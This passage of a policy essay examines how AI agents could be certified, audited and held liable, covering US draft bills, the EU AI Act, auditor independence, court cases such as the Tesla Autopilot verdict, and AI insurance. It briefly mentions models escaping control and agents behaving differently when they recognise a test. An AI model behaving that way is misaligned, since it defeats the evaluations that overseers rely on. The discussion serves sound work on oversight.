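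To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan of its tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Center could grant the licence only if it found that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if the firm departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or verified models that turned out not to be safe enough.

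The draft's sponsors turned this part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill is now with a House committee. It would require annual independent audits of large developers, but only the very largest would need ongoing assessment by a licensed firm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, puts that group at roughly five companies.

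Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill that has no licences, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that they would assess developers every 180 days. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves as qualified and that the department could never set standards for them.

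The European Union's AI Act already includes a version of licensing. It requires a conformity assessment before a developer can sell a high-risk AI system. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer assesses itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, as PIP's breast implants did. So do many medical devices and other products that needed one before they contained AI.

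General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment, but the European Commission has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence their outside evaluators should have (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

| Design | Who approves the certifier | Who chooses and pays it | Who receives the results | What a bad result can stop |
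|---|---|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft | The Center, by granting a licence | The developer chooses; the draft does not specify who pays | The Center, and state attorneys general who opt in | Nothing automatically, though breaking the rules can lead to fines and court orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves | The developer | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if there is an imminent risk | A court may suspend the model, at first for 45 days |
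| EU AI Act, where a notified body is required | A national authority | The developer | The developer; authorities and other notified bodies learn of refusals | The sale of the system |

### Choosing and paying the certifier

All three designs in the table let the developer choose its certifier, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits. The objection that certifiers will compete by being lenient applies most strongly to Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors under the draft to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft prohibits payment that depends on the results, according to Bot Mutiny, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again.

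The EU makes it harder for developers to shop around for a certifier. A developer applying to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse or withdraw. These rules help stop a developer from trying several firms and keeping the best result, but they don't stop it from going straight to the firm known for being the most lenient.

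The House draft has the best protection after a certifier is chosen, because the Center could order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" the certifier's findings. These audits would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, especially if the Center insisted on a different firm and chose cases at random, but the draft requires neither. The draft also lets the Center discipline certifiers, much as the PCAOB disciplines accounting firms, and it shields certifiers from most lawsuits.

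The draft's standard would leave a lot of room for leniency. A certifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property in certain ways. Two honest certifiers could easily disagree about a new model's benefits, and even more easily about the probability that it escapes control. A developer that knew their views could choose the more optimistic certifier without anyone breaking the rules.

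None of the three designs includes random assignment or central payment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closer. It proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, because developers still select the outside firms that assess them. Congress could build on the House draft, which lets the Center collect fees from large developers to cover its costs. If those fees also paid the certifiers and the Center assigned certifiers at random, the scheme would have most of the features that worked in Gujarat.

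### Access and secrecy

The House draft improves most on the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI by making access a legal requirement. A developer would have to give its certifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the certifier would have to describe any important limits in its report. Unlike Apollo's team at OpenAI, the certifier could ask to speak to any employee with relevant information.

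Notified bodies in Europe can see the data used to train and test a system, and run their own tests if the developer's are unconvincing. If nothing else is enough, they can demand access to the model itself, including its parameters.

The public would learn less than it does from METR. The House draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests, and the Center would publish only periodic summaries of findings across all audits. Developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, with redactions allowed, but would not have to publish the certifier's verdict on them.

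A certifier may write more frankly if its report goes only to the government. But an insurer choosing between two models would not know which developer had received the worse report. Outside scientists couldn't spot a careless certifier either, so oversight would depend on the Center reading the reports well. Illinois has rules on publishing audit results, according to the Transparency Coalition, but they may not last because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override the Illinois law.

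### What happens after a failed audit

Under the House draft, if an audit finds that a developer has broken its own safety framework, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order making it comply. That fine is small for the companies involved, since a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day.

If the framework itself is too weak, the certifier recommends changes and the developer has to respond. The certifier then signs an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Center could require some corrections by rule, but the draft itself doesn't require a developer to follow the recommendations or stop using the model in the meantime.

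The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The orders could cover development as well as deployment, so the government could act while a company was still using a model only internally.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on a similar scale. Hashim reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

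A court would offer some protection against an administration that wanted to punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Department of Defense. But evidence of an imminent disaster may arrive too late to prevent it, and a judge who gives the evaluators' findings no special weight has to settle technical questions that took them months. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

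Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted in law, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino also said the company would revise the wording on state laws. In June, Anthropic had publicly called for at least one "qualified" independent evaluator per developer (Quartz, 2026), so some test of evaluators' qualifications would bring the bill closer to the company's stated policy.

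Only the European system makes a certificate a condition of sale, and only it would clearly require a new decision before some increases in autonomy. A developer needs a new conformity assessment if it changes a high-risk system's intended purpose, or makes an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Removing a human check from a biometric system could well require a new assessment. Certificates also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a notified body can suspend one sooner.

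The House draft handles changes by requiring more reports. A certifier that learned of new capabilities would have seven days to tell the Center that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the developer would have another seven to respond. That is fast for regulation, but an agent inside the company could do a lot of work in two weeks.

### Defining independence

The White House Accord of September also relies on outside assessors, and people who run such assessments have complained about it. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might also help design a company's safety controls and then assess them.

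Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured established, accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), whose writer has a similar interest, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from firms that undercut them. The complaint is still correct, but legislators should be wary of letting existing audit firms write the entry requirements.

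Evaluators have proposed their own definition. In September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that no AI developer own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or offer it any reward that depends on the findings.

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Someone could negotiate a much higher salary with the company they were evaluating and still count as independent. Patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them, which suggests this gap is serious. A licence could close it by barring assessors from joining a developer for a year or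 two after auditing it, though that might put off some of the few people able to do the work.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. The House draft's legal right of access would solve only part of this problem, because a developer that couldn't shut out its current certifier could still hire a different one next time.

### Are there enough assessors?

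A rough calculation suggests that auditors are in short supply. METR's November assessment of a single question at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. A full audit under the House draft would cover the developer's management, its monitoring and several kinds of catastrophic risk. If that involved ten questions of the same size, each audit would take five years of one person's work. Auditing five developers twice a year would need about 50 people full time, which is more than METR's entire staff of about 35.

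Fifty people is a small number for a government or a large accounting firm, so funding could solve much of this shortage within a few years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined whether making it a profession would help. The British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. interface, a European think tank, has urged the EU and its member states to fund assessors so that supply can meet demand.

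Having too few certifiers would also weaken the threat to revoke a licence. If only three firms could assess the largest developers, revoking one's licence might leave a developer with nobody to audit it. Finance has had this problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four big accounting firms. When KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, it paid $456 million and prosecutors agreed not to put it on trial. Many observers thought they feared losing one of the four remaining firms. A regulator could prepare for this by adopting penalties that leave a certifier in business, such as fines or bans on individual assessors.

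More people won't help much without good tests. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains "notoriously difficult," according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Assessors must also predict how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

In a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An auditor of the claims agent could make the same mistake by checking only whether payments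 were correct on average and missing that customers with foreign invoices waited weeks for their money.

Because of these doubts, some groups argue that governments should do the early assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners and add accredited private firms only once there is "a robust market that can resist capture" (ARI, 2026). The government would still make the final decision on whether a developer had met its obligations. Governments would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually at lower pay, but they would need to hire some of them anyway to supervise private certifiers.

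Licensing could start sooner for narrow uses such as insurance claims, because a regulator could hire ordinary claims handlers to recheck a certifier's work.

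## Who pays when the decision was wrong?

A regulator that rechecks payments can identify which certifiers made mistakes, but only after somebody has lost money. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, affects how much each of the four parties could lose by approving more autonomy too soon, and so how careful each has reason to be.

### Ways to assign a loss

Under negligence law, people who cause harm must pay for it if they failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

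Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. The injured person must still show that the product was defective.

A contract can then move the cost to someone else through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover another's losses. The developer could promise to reimburse the insurer for the agent's mistakes, or the insurer could promise to cover the developer's losses if customers sue the developer.

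In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. That party is best placed to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent, and will take the precaution if it is worthwhile.

### A $15,000 check or a $60,000 check

Suppose the claims agent misreads some account numbers and each year sends strangers 40 payments of $1,000 that nobody can recover, a loss of $40,000 a year. The developer could halve the errors for $15,000 a year by making the software read each number twice. The insurer could also halve them by having staff phone customers to confirm their details, but that would cost $60,000.

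Either check would prevent $20,000 of losses, but only the developer's would save more than it costs. It would reduce the total cost of errors and checking from $40,000 to $35,000, while the insurer's would raise it to $80,000. The table shows what each company would do if customers always claimed what the law allowed and courts applied Hand's formula.

| Who must pay by law | Without a contract about errors | If the two companies can bargain |
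|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No check; customers lose $40,000 | The same, because neither company gains from a check |
| The insurer, if negligent | No check; customers lose $40,000, because a $60,000 check is more than reasonable care requires | The same, unless courts expect a careful insurer to buy the developer's check |
| The insurer, always | No check; the insurer loses $40,000 | The insurer pays the developer between $15,000 and $20,000 to check |
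| The developer, if negligent | The developer checks; customers lose the remaining $20,000 | The same |
| The developer, always | The developer checks, at a total cost of $35,000 | The same, unless the contract moves the loss to the insurer |

If the insurer must always pay, a contract solves the problem, because the insurer can buy the cheaper check. But the customers aren't party to that contract. The errors cost an average of $1 per claim across 40,000 claims, so no customer would negotiate about them in advance.

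A contract can also remove the developer's reason to add a check. Suppose the law makes the developer pay, but the developer's contract limits its share to $20,000 a year and the insurer covers the rest. The developer would then pay $20,000 in damages with or without the check, so it would save $15,000 by leaving the check out. In this example, leaving it out is cheaper for the developer under any limit below $35,000. An insurer that knew the developer could add the check would insist on it, but the insurer may not know.

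The developer also has less reason to check if few customers file claims. If only half do, it would spend $20,000 without the check and $25,000 with it, including the check itself. The check saves the developer money only if more than three-quarters of the errors lead to a claim. Most people would notice a missing $1,000 payment, but many would miss a small underpayment.

Who can prevent an error most cheaply also depends on the kind of error. The insurer can limit the agent's total daily payments at almost no cost, and it knows better than the developer what a normal day looks like. If the developer had to pay for every error, the insurer would have less reason to set that limit.

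### Developers under European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), rewrites the EU's rules on strict product liability. It covers products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

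The directive also helps claimants get evidence that only the developer has. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

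A developer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that removed the doctor's approval step from a medical AI system might meet this test if the change increased the risk and the developer had not foreseen it in its risk assessment. But if the developer had supplied a setting that turned approval off, the developer could hardly claim that the change was unforeseen. The hospital and the developer can recover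 money from each other under national law, but no contract between them can reduce what they owe the patient.

The directive would not help the insurer's customers recover a missing $1,000. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. The customers would have to rely on their insurance contract or other national laws.

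### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. One of the most important cases on autonomy concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through a junction at about 62 miles per hour into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

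In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the claimants. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025), which left the claims about the car's design and warnings.

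The claimants argued that the car should have had three features: geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first two would have limited or supervised the car's autonomy. In effect, the jury held Tesla partly responsible for giving drivers too much freedom to use Autopilot, even though the driver had made an obvious mistake.

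The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the verdict is wrong. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the brief says that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for nonexistent threats, and that large awards will deter companies from offering new safety technology.

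The point about the accelerator is strong. But at least two of the features were technically possible, because General Motors had since 2017 sold a driver-assistance system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. It is harder to know whether they would have changed McGee's behaviour. Drivers may be less willing to look away from a road where they can't use Autopilot.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments in the appeal, which could still change or cancel the award. A state bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability and punitive damages died in committee in March, according to Electrek, but its sponsor could reintroduce it. For now, the case shows that a developer can't assume a human supervisor will take all the blame.

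### Deployers and Air Canada's chatbot

A much smaller case tested whether a company could blame its AI system. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of the site, was not to accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the chatbot's deadline, but could not get the refund.

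In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

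The claims insurer probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming its agent either. Even careful testing of the agent might not protect the insurer, because it owes customers the sums promised in their policies. If a payment goes to a stranger, the customer can still demand the money.

The tribunal in the Air Canada case did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough, because the airline gave it no information about how its chatbot worked. It also rejected a defence based on the airline's contract because Air Canada had not supplied the relevant terms. A company with stronger evidence or a clear disclaimer might do better, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Few people would spend months pursuing C$650, so such cases may give deployers only a weak reason to be careful.

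### Who can sue a certifier?

Courts have long limited who can sue an auditor for carelessness. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. The auditors supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet and knew that Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing a copy and lost the money when Stern went bankrupt.

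In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that the lender could not recover from the auditors for negligence, because it had neither a contract with them nor a similarly close relationship. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Auditors could still be liable to lenders for fraud, for instance if they certified accounts without genuinely believing them.

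Later courts set different limits. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court let people sue if the auditor could have foreseen that they would rely on the accounts, but the state's legislature narrowed that rule in 1995. In 1985 New York allowed a third party to sue if the auditor knew that the party would rely on the audit for a particular purpose and had dealt with that party in some way. California rejected New Jersey's broad approach in 1992. Federal law goes further for some investors. They can sue over misstatements in audited accounts used to sell new shares, and the auditor then has to show that it investigated properly.

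Under New York's approach, the insurer could sue a certifier it had hired to certify the claims agent, but a customer who had never heard of the certificate probably could not. Courts may hold certifiers liable to more people when the injuries are physical, as a French appeal court did when it found PIP's certifier negligent.

There is good reason to put some limit on a certifier's liability. A certifier might charge $20,000 to assess an agent that handles millions of dollars in claims. If it had to cover every loss, it would have to charge far more or refuse the work. But if only the client can sue, others who bear the losses can't make the certifier pay for careless work.

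### Why regulators seldom pay

People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits many negligence claims but exempts policy decisions left to officials' discretion. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to aircraft certification. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people in 1973, families argued that federal officials should not have certified the aircraft, because a lavatory waste bin did not meet fire standards. The court rejected their claim because the agency's choice to spot-check manufacturers' work was a policy decision.

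An agency has less protection when it breaks a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family pursue a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required.

Together, these cases could give an agency an awkward reason to keep its standards vague. It may face lawsuits if it promises that no AI agent will gain autonomy without passing a particular test and staff then skip the test. An agency that promises only to use its judgement is harder to sue.

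States have their own rules. California generally protects public bodies from claims over discretionary permit decisions, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car would normally have to sue the company that operates it. This may be sensible, since regulators already have reasons to be too cautious and taxpayers would pay the damages. But regulators then need other reasons to be careful, such as public criticism or the risk of losing their jobs.

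### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will move responsibility away from the driver when the government authorises a car to drive itself. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle if it can travel safely and legally in specified places and circumstances without a person monitoring it. The safety standard must aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. Each vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it up to the required standard.

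Some authorised vehicles will need a person in the driving seat who can take over. While the car drives itself, that person is the "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence because of how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the police can't prosecute the user, but the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

The Act also sets out when responsibility returns to the user.

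- If the car asks the user to take control, the user is generally responsible once the time allowed for the handover has ended.
- The user remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car parked illegally.
- A user who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside the authorised area loses the protection.
- If the government withdraws the authorisation and the user couldn't reasonably have known, the protection continues.

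This protection covers offences and penalty charges. An earlier law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation and requires the government to list vehicles that can safely drive themselves. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to work out whether the software or a faulty sensor caused the crash. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer.

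The central parts of the 2024 Act were not yet in force in June 2026. The government's consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage by early September.

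Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older rules for private hire cars. A licensed driver sits in each car and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. In October the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. So there is no evidence yet on whether Britain's new division of responsibility makes companies more careful or gets victims compensated faster.

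### Should liability increase with autonomy?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, proposes a similar shift for AI agents: users would bear most of the liability at lower levels of autonomy, and developers would bear more as agents became more independent. Its five levels differ from those of Feng and colleagues. The main text starts the shift at level 4, but the summary starts it at level 3.

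Developers would then have a reason to build better controls. If they faced more liability for agents that could spend money without permission, they might add an approval step or make it easier for users to intervene. The proposal would also protect people from blame for actions they had no realistic way to stop.

But deployers often choose the level of autonomy. If the insurer removed its approval step, it could save $80,000 a year in staff costs and pass some of its liability to the developer. Interface recognises this risk and argues that users should still have a duty to choose and oversee agents carefully. It also notes that levels are hard to measure, and that AI agents have no equivalent of the government authorisation that self-driving cars in Britain will need.

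Authorisation settles in advance where a system may act alone and which company is responsible for it. Without it, the insurer and the developer could argue after every mistake about who had been in control. The level of autonomy doesn't show who can prevent an error most cheaply, because that depends on the kind of error. The level would therefore be a poor rule for dividing the costs, though courts could use it as evidence of who had control.

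### Should a certificate protect a developer from lawsuits?

A 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the developer could have used the certificate in its defence.

Supporters of this kind of protection reasonably worry that a jury, which sees the one accident that happened, may underestimate how hard it was to foresee. Business groups made essentially the same complaint about the Tesla verdict. A certificate sets the standard beforehand. It would also give developers a reason to accept outside assessment voluntarily, and a small company could find out what it had to do without first losing an expensive lawsuit.

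The protection works well only if the certifier asks for the right precautions. In the account-number example, a good certifier would require the developer to add the $15,000 check, and customers would bear the remaining $20,000 of losses. If the certifier missed the problem, a developer with complete protection would have no financial reason to add the check, and customers would lose the full $40,000. Developers would also gain more from finding a lenient certifier, because an easy certificate would save them damages as well as time.

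Lawsuits can also reveal faults that certifiers have missed, because claimants can demand internal records. A complete defence would end many cases before claimants obtained those records. Under the EU's revised directive, by contrast, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a relevant safety rule, and following the rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

Limited protection seems easier to justify. A certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could overturn with evidence. The presumption should lapse if the developer hid information, changed the system or let customers use it outside the certified limits. Alternatively, the law could protect certified developers only from punitive damages, so that victims still received compensation. Protecting both the certifier and the developer without creating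 a fund for victims would leave the losses with people who never agreed to the risk.

### Could insurance companies decide?

A liability insurer pays when its customers cause harm, so it has a direct reason to find out which AI agents are safe. It could refuse to cover the claims agent, charge more for a $1,000 limit than for a $200 one, or require a daily cap on payments. It could also compare losses across many customers, which no single deployer can do. Fire insurers had a similar interest in accurate tests when they helped establish Underwriters Laboratories.

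Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, available for general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Companies can infer from an exclusion that an insurer is worried, but not which agents are safe. Exclusions may also leave victims without compensation if the company that harmed them is too small to pay.

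The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, offers insurance for AI agents and is trying to combine it with certification. Companies can have their agents tested and audited against its standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and wider harm to society.

In October 2026 AIUC joined the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, to offer a certification of business risks from AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind. Accountants have long checked records and controls, and their profession already has rules on independence. But those rules did not prevent the Enron scandal, and an accountant who can check whether a company keeps logs may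 not know whether its agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it both writes the standard and sells insurance. An easier standard could bring in more certified customers, but a stricter one could reduce claims, so its preference depends on how much of the losses it bears. Suppose an agent will probably cause $60,000 in claims a year, and its owner will pay a $50,000 premium. A company that pays the claims expects to lose $10,000, so it should refuse or demand improvements. A company that only arranges the policy, for a 15% commission, would earn $7,500 while other insurers pay the claims.

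A firm in this position could reduce the conflict by paying a substantial share of the claims, publishing how often certified agents cause losses, and letting an independent body control the standard. Customers should also be able to use the same certificate to buy insurance elsewhere. Otherwise, a company might choose the standard to get cheap insurance, even if another test would reveal more about its agent.

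Even an insurer that pays all the claims itself has no financial reason to care about losses that its policies exclude, that customers never notice, or that exceed its coverage limit. If that limit is $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an AI system causes $50 million of harm or $50 billion.

Insurers also depend on their customers having accidents at different times. If thousands of companies use the same model, a faulty update could produce claims from all of them in one week. An insurer might respond by limiting how many users of the same model it covers, or by excluding faults that affect many of them at once. Excluding those faults would protect the insurer but leave deployers without cover for the failures they can do least to prevent.
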